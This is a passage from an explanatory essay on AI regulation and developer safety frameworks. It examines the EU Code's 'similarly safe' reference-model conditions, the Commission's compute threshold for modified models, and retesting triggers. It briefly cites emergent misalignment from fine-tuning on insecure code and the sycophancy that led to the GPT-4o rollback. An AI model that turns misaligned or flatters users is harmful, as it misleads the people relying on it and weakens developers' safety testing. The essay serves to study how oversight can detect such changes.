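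OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of training on a pretrained model, so the April version may not have been trained from the version it replaced. The lesson still applies to fine-tuning, because a developer who tests the new model directly can still rely too much on the old one by assuming that tests written for the old model cover the ways the new one could fail.

### What counts as "similarly safe"

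The EU's Code offers lighter treatment to a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model". It applies only to the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions, which a developer has to meet separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
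- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains in capability that add no material risk.
- There are no known differences, including in capabilities and propensities, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

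These conditions are stricter than trusting the base, because they require running benchmarks on the new model. But under the benchmark condition, a higher score counts as a sign of more risk, which makes sense for capabilities but does little to detect a changed tendency. The other two conditions cover tendencies, but they depend on what the developer can foresee, and even experts failed to foresee emergent misalignment.

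The reference model can also be a weak point. A model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison may then rely on a base that nobody examined thoroughly.

Developers also have to update their risk report when further training materially changes a model's capabilities or propensities. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model, though they can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. Developers often can't tell whether a change is material without testing, so the Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and may define them by time, training compute or stage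 of development.

### Is compute a good stand-in for behavioural change?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible under EU law as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

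If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

Fine-tuning rarely uses anywhere near a third of the original training compute. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold for a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens is about 2 trillion. If each of 6,000 insecure-code examples has 500 tokens, one pass through them uses 3 million tokens, or about 1/650,000 of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

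Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues' two insecure-code models must have taken almost the same compute to train, so the Commission could not set a compute threshold that separates the misaligned one from the other.

The Commission has reasonable grounds for using compute anyway. Modifiers can estimate it before they start, and setting the threshold as a fraction of the original compute applies the same standard to large and small models. Compute is probably also a better guide to new capabilities than to tendencies, since teaching a model a lot of new material usually takes a lot of training. Finally, the threshold determines who has a provider's legal duties, without certifying that smaller modifications are safe.

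The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies with the law. Orrick implies that the original provider must, even if it had no part in the change. That provider may not know that the fine-tuned model exists, and the company that made the model may have no duty under these rules to test it.

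The rules are different when developers modify their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run, including fine-tuning and quantisation, as part of the life of one model. Two versions can therefore legally be the same model even if they behave very differently. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing them throughout their lives, so a new version isn't exempt from testing just because it is legally the same model.

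### When developers test again

Developers' safety frameworks have used similar triggers. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required a full assessment when automated tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

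Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures show how developers have approached the problem but may not reflect current policy. Google DeepMind's document had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and includes sections on risk reports and their external review.

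Triggers like the 2024 ones suit those frameworks, which were mainly meant to detect dangerous capabilities. They would be much too coarse for tendencies, since a few hours of fine-tuning can change how a model treats its users without making it more capable.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to a rule that suits tendencies better. It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality would block a release even when user trials looked good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and added tests for sycophancy.
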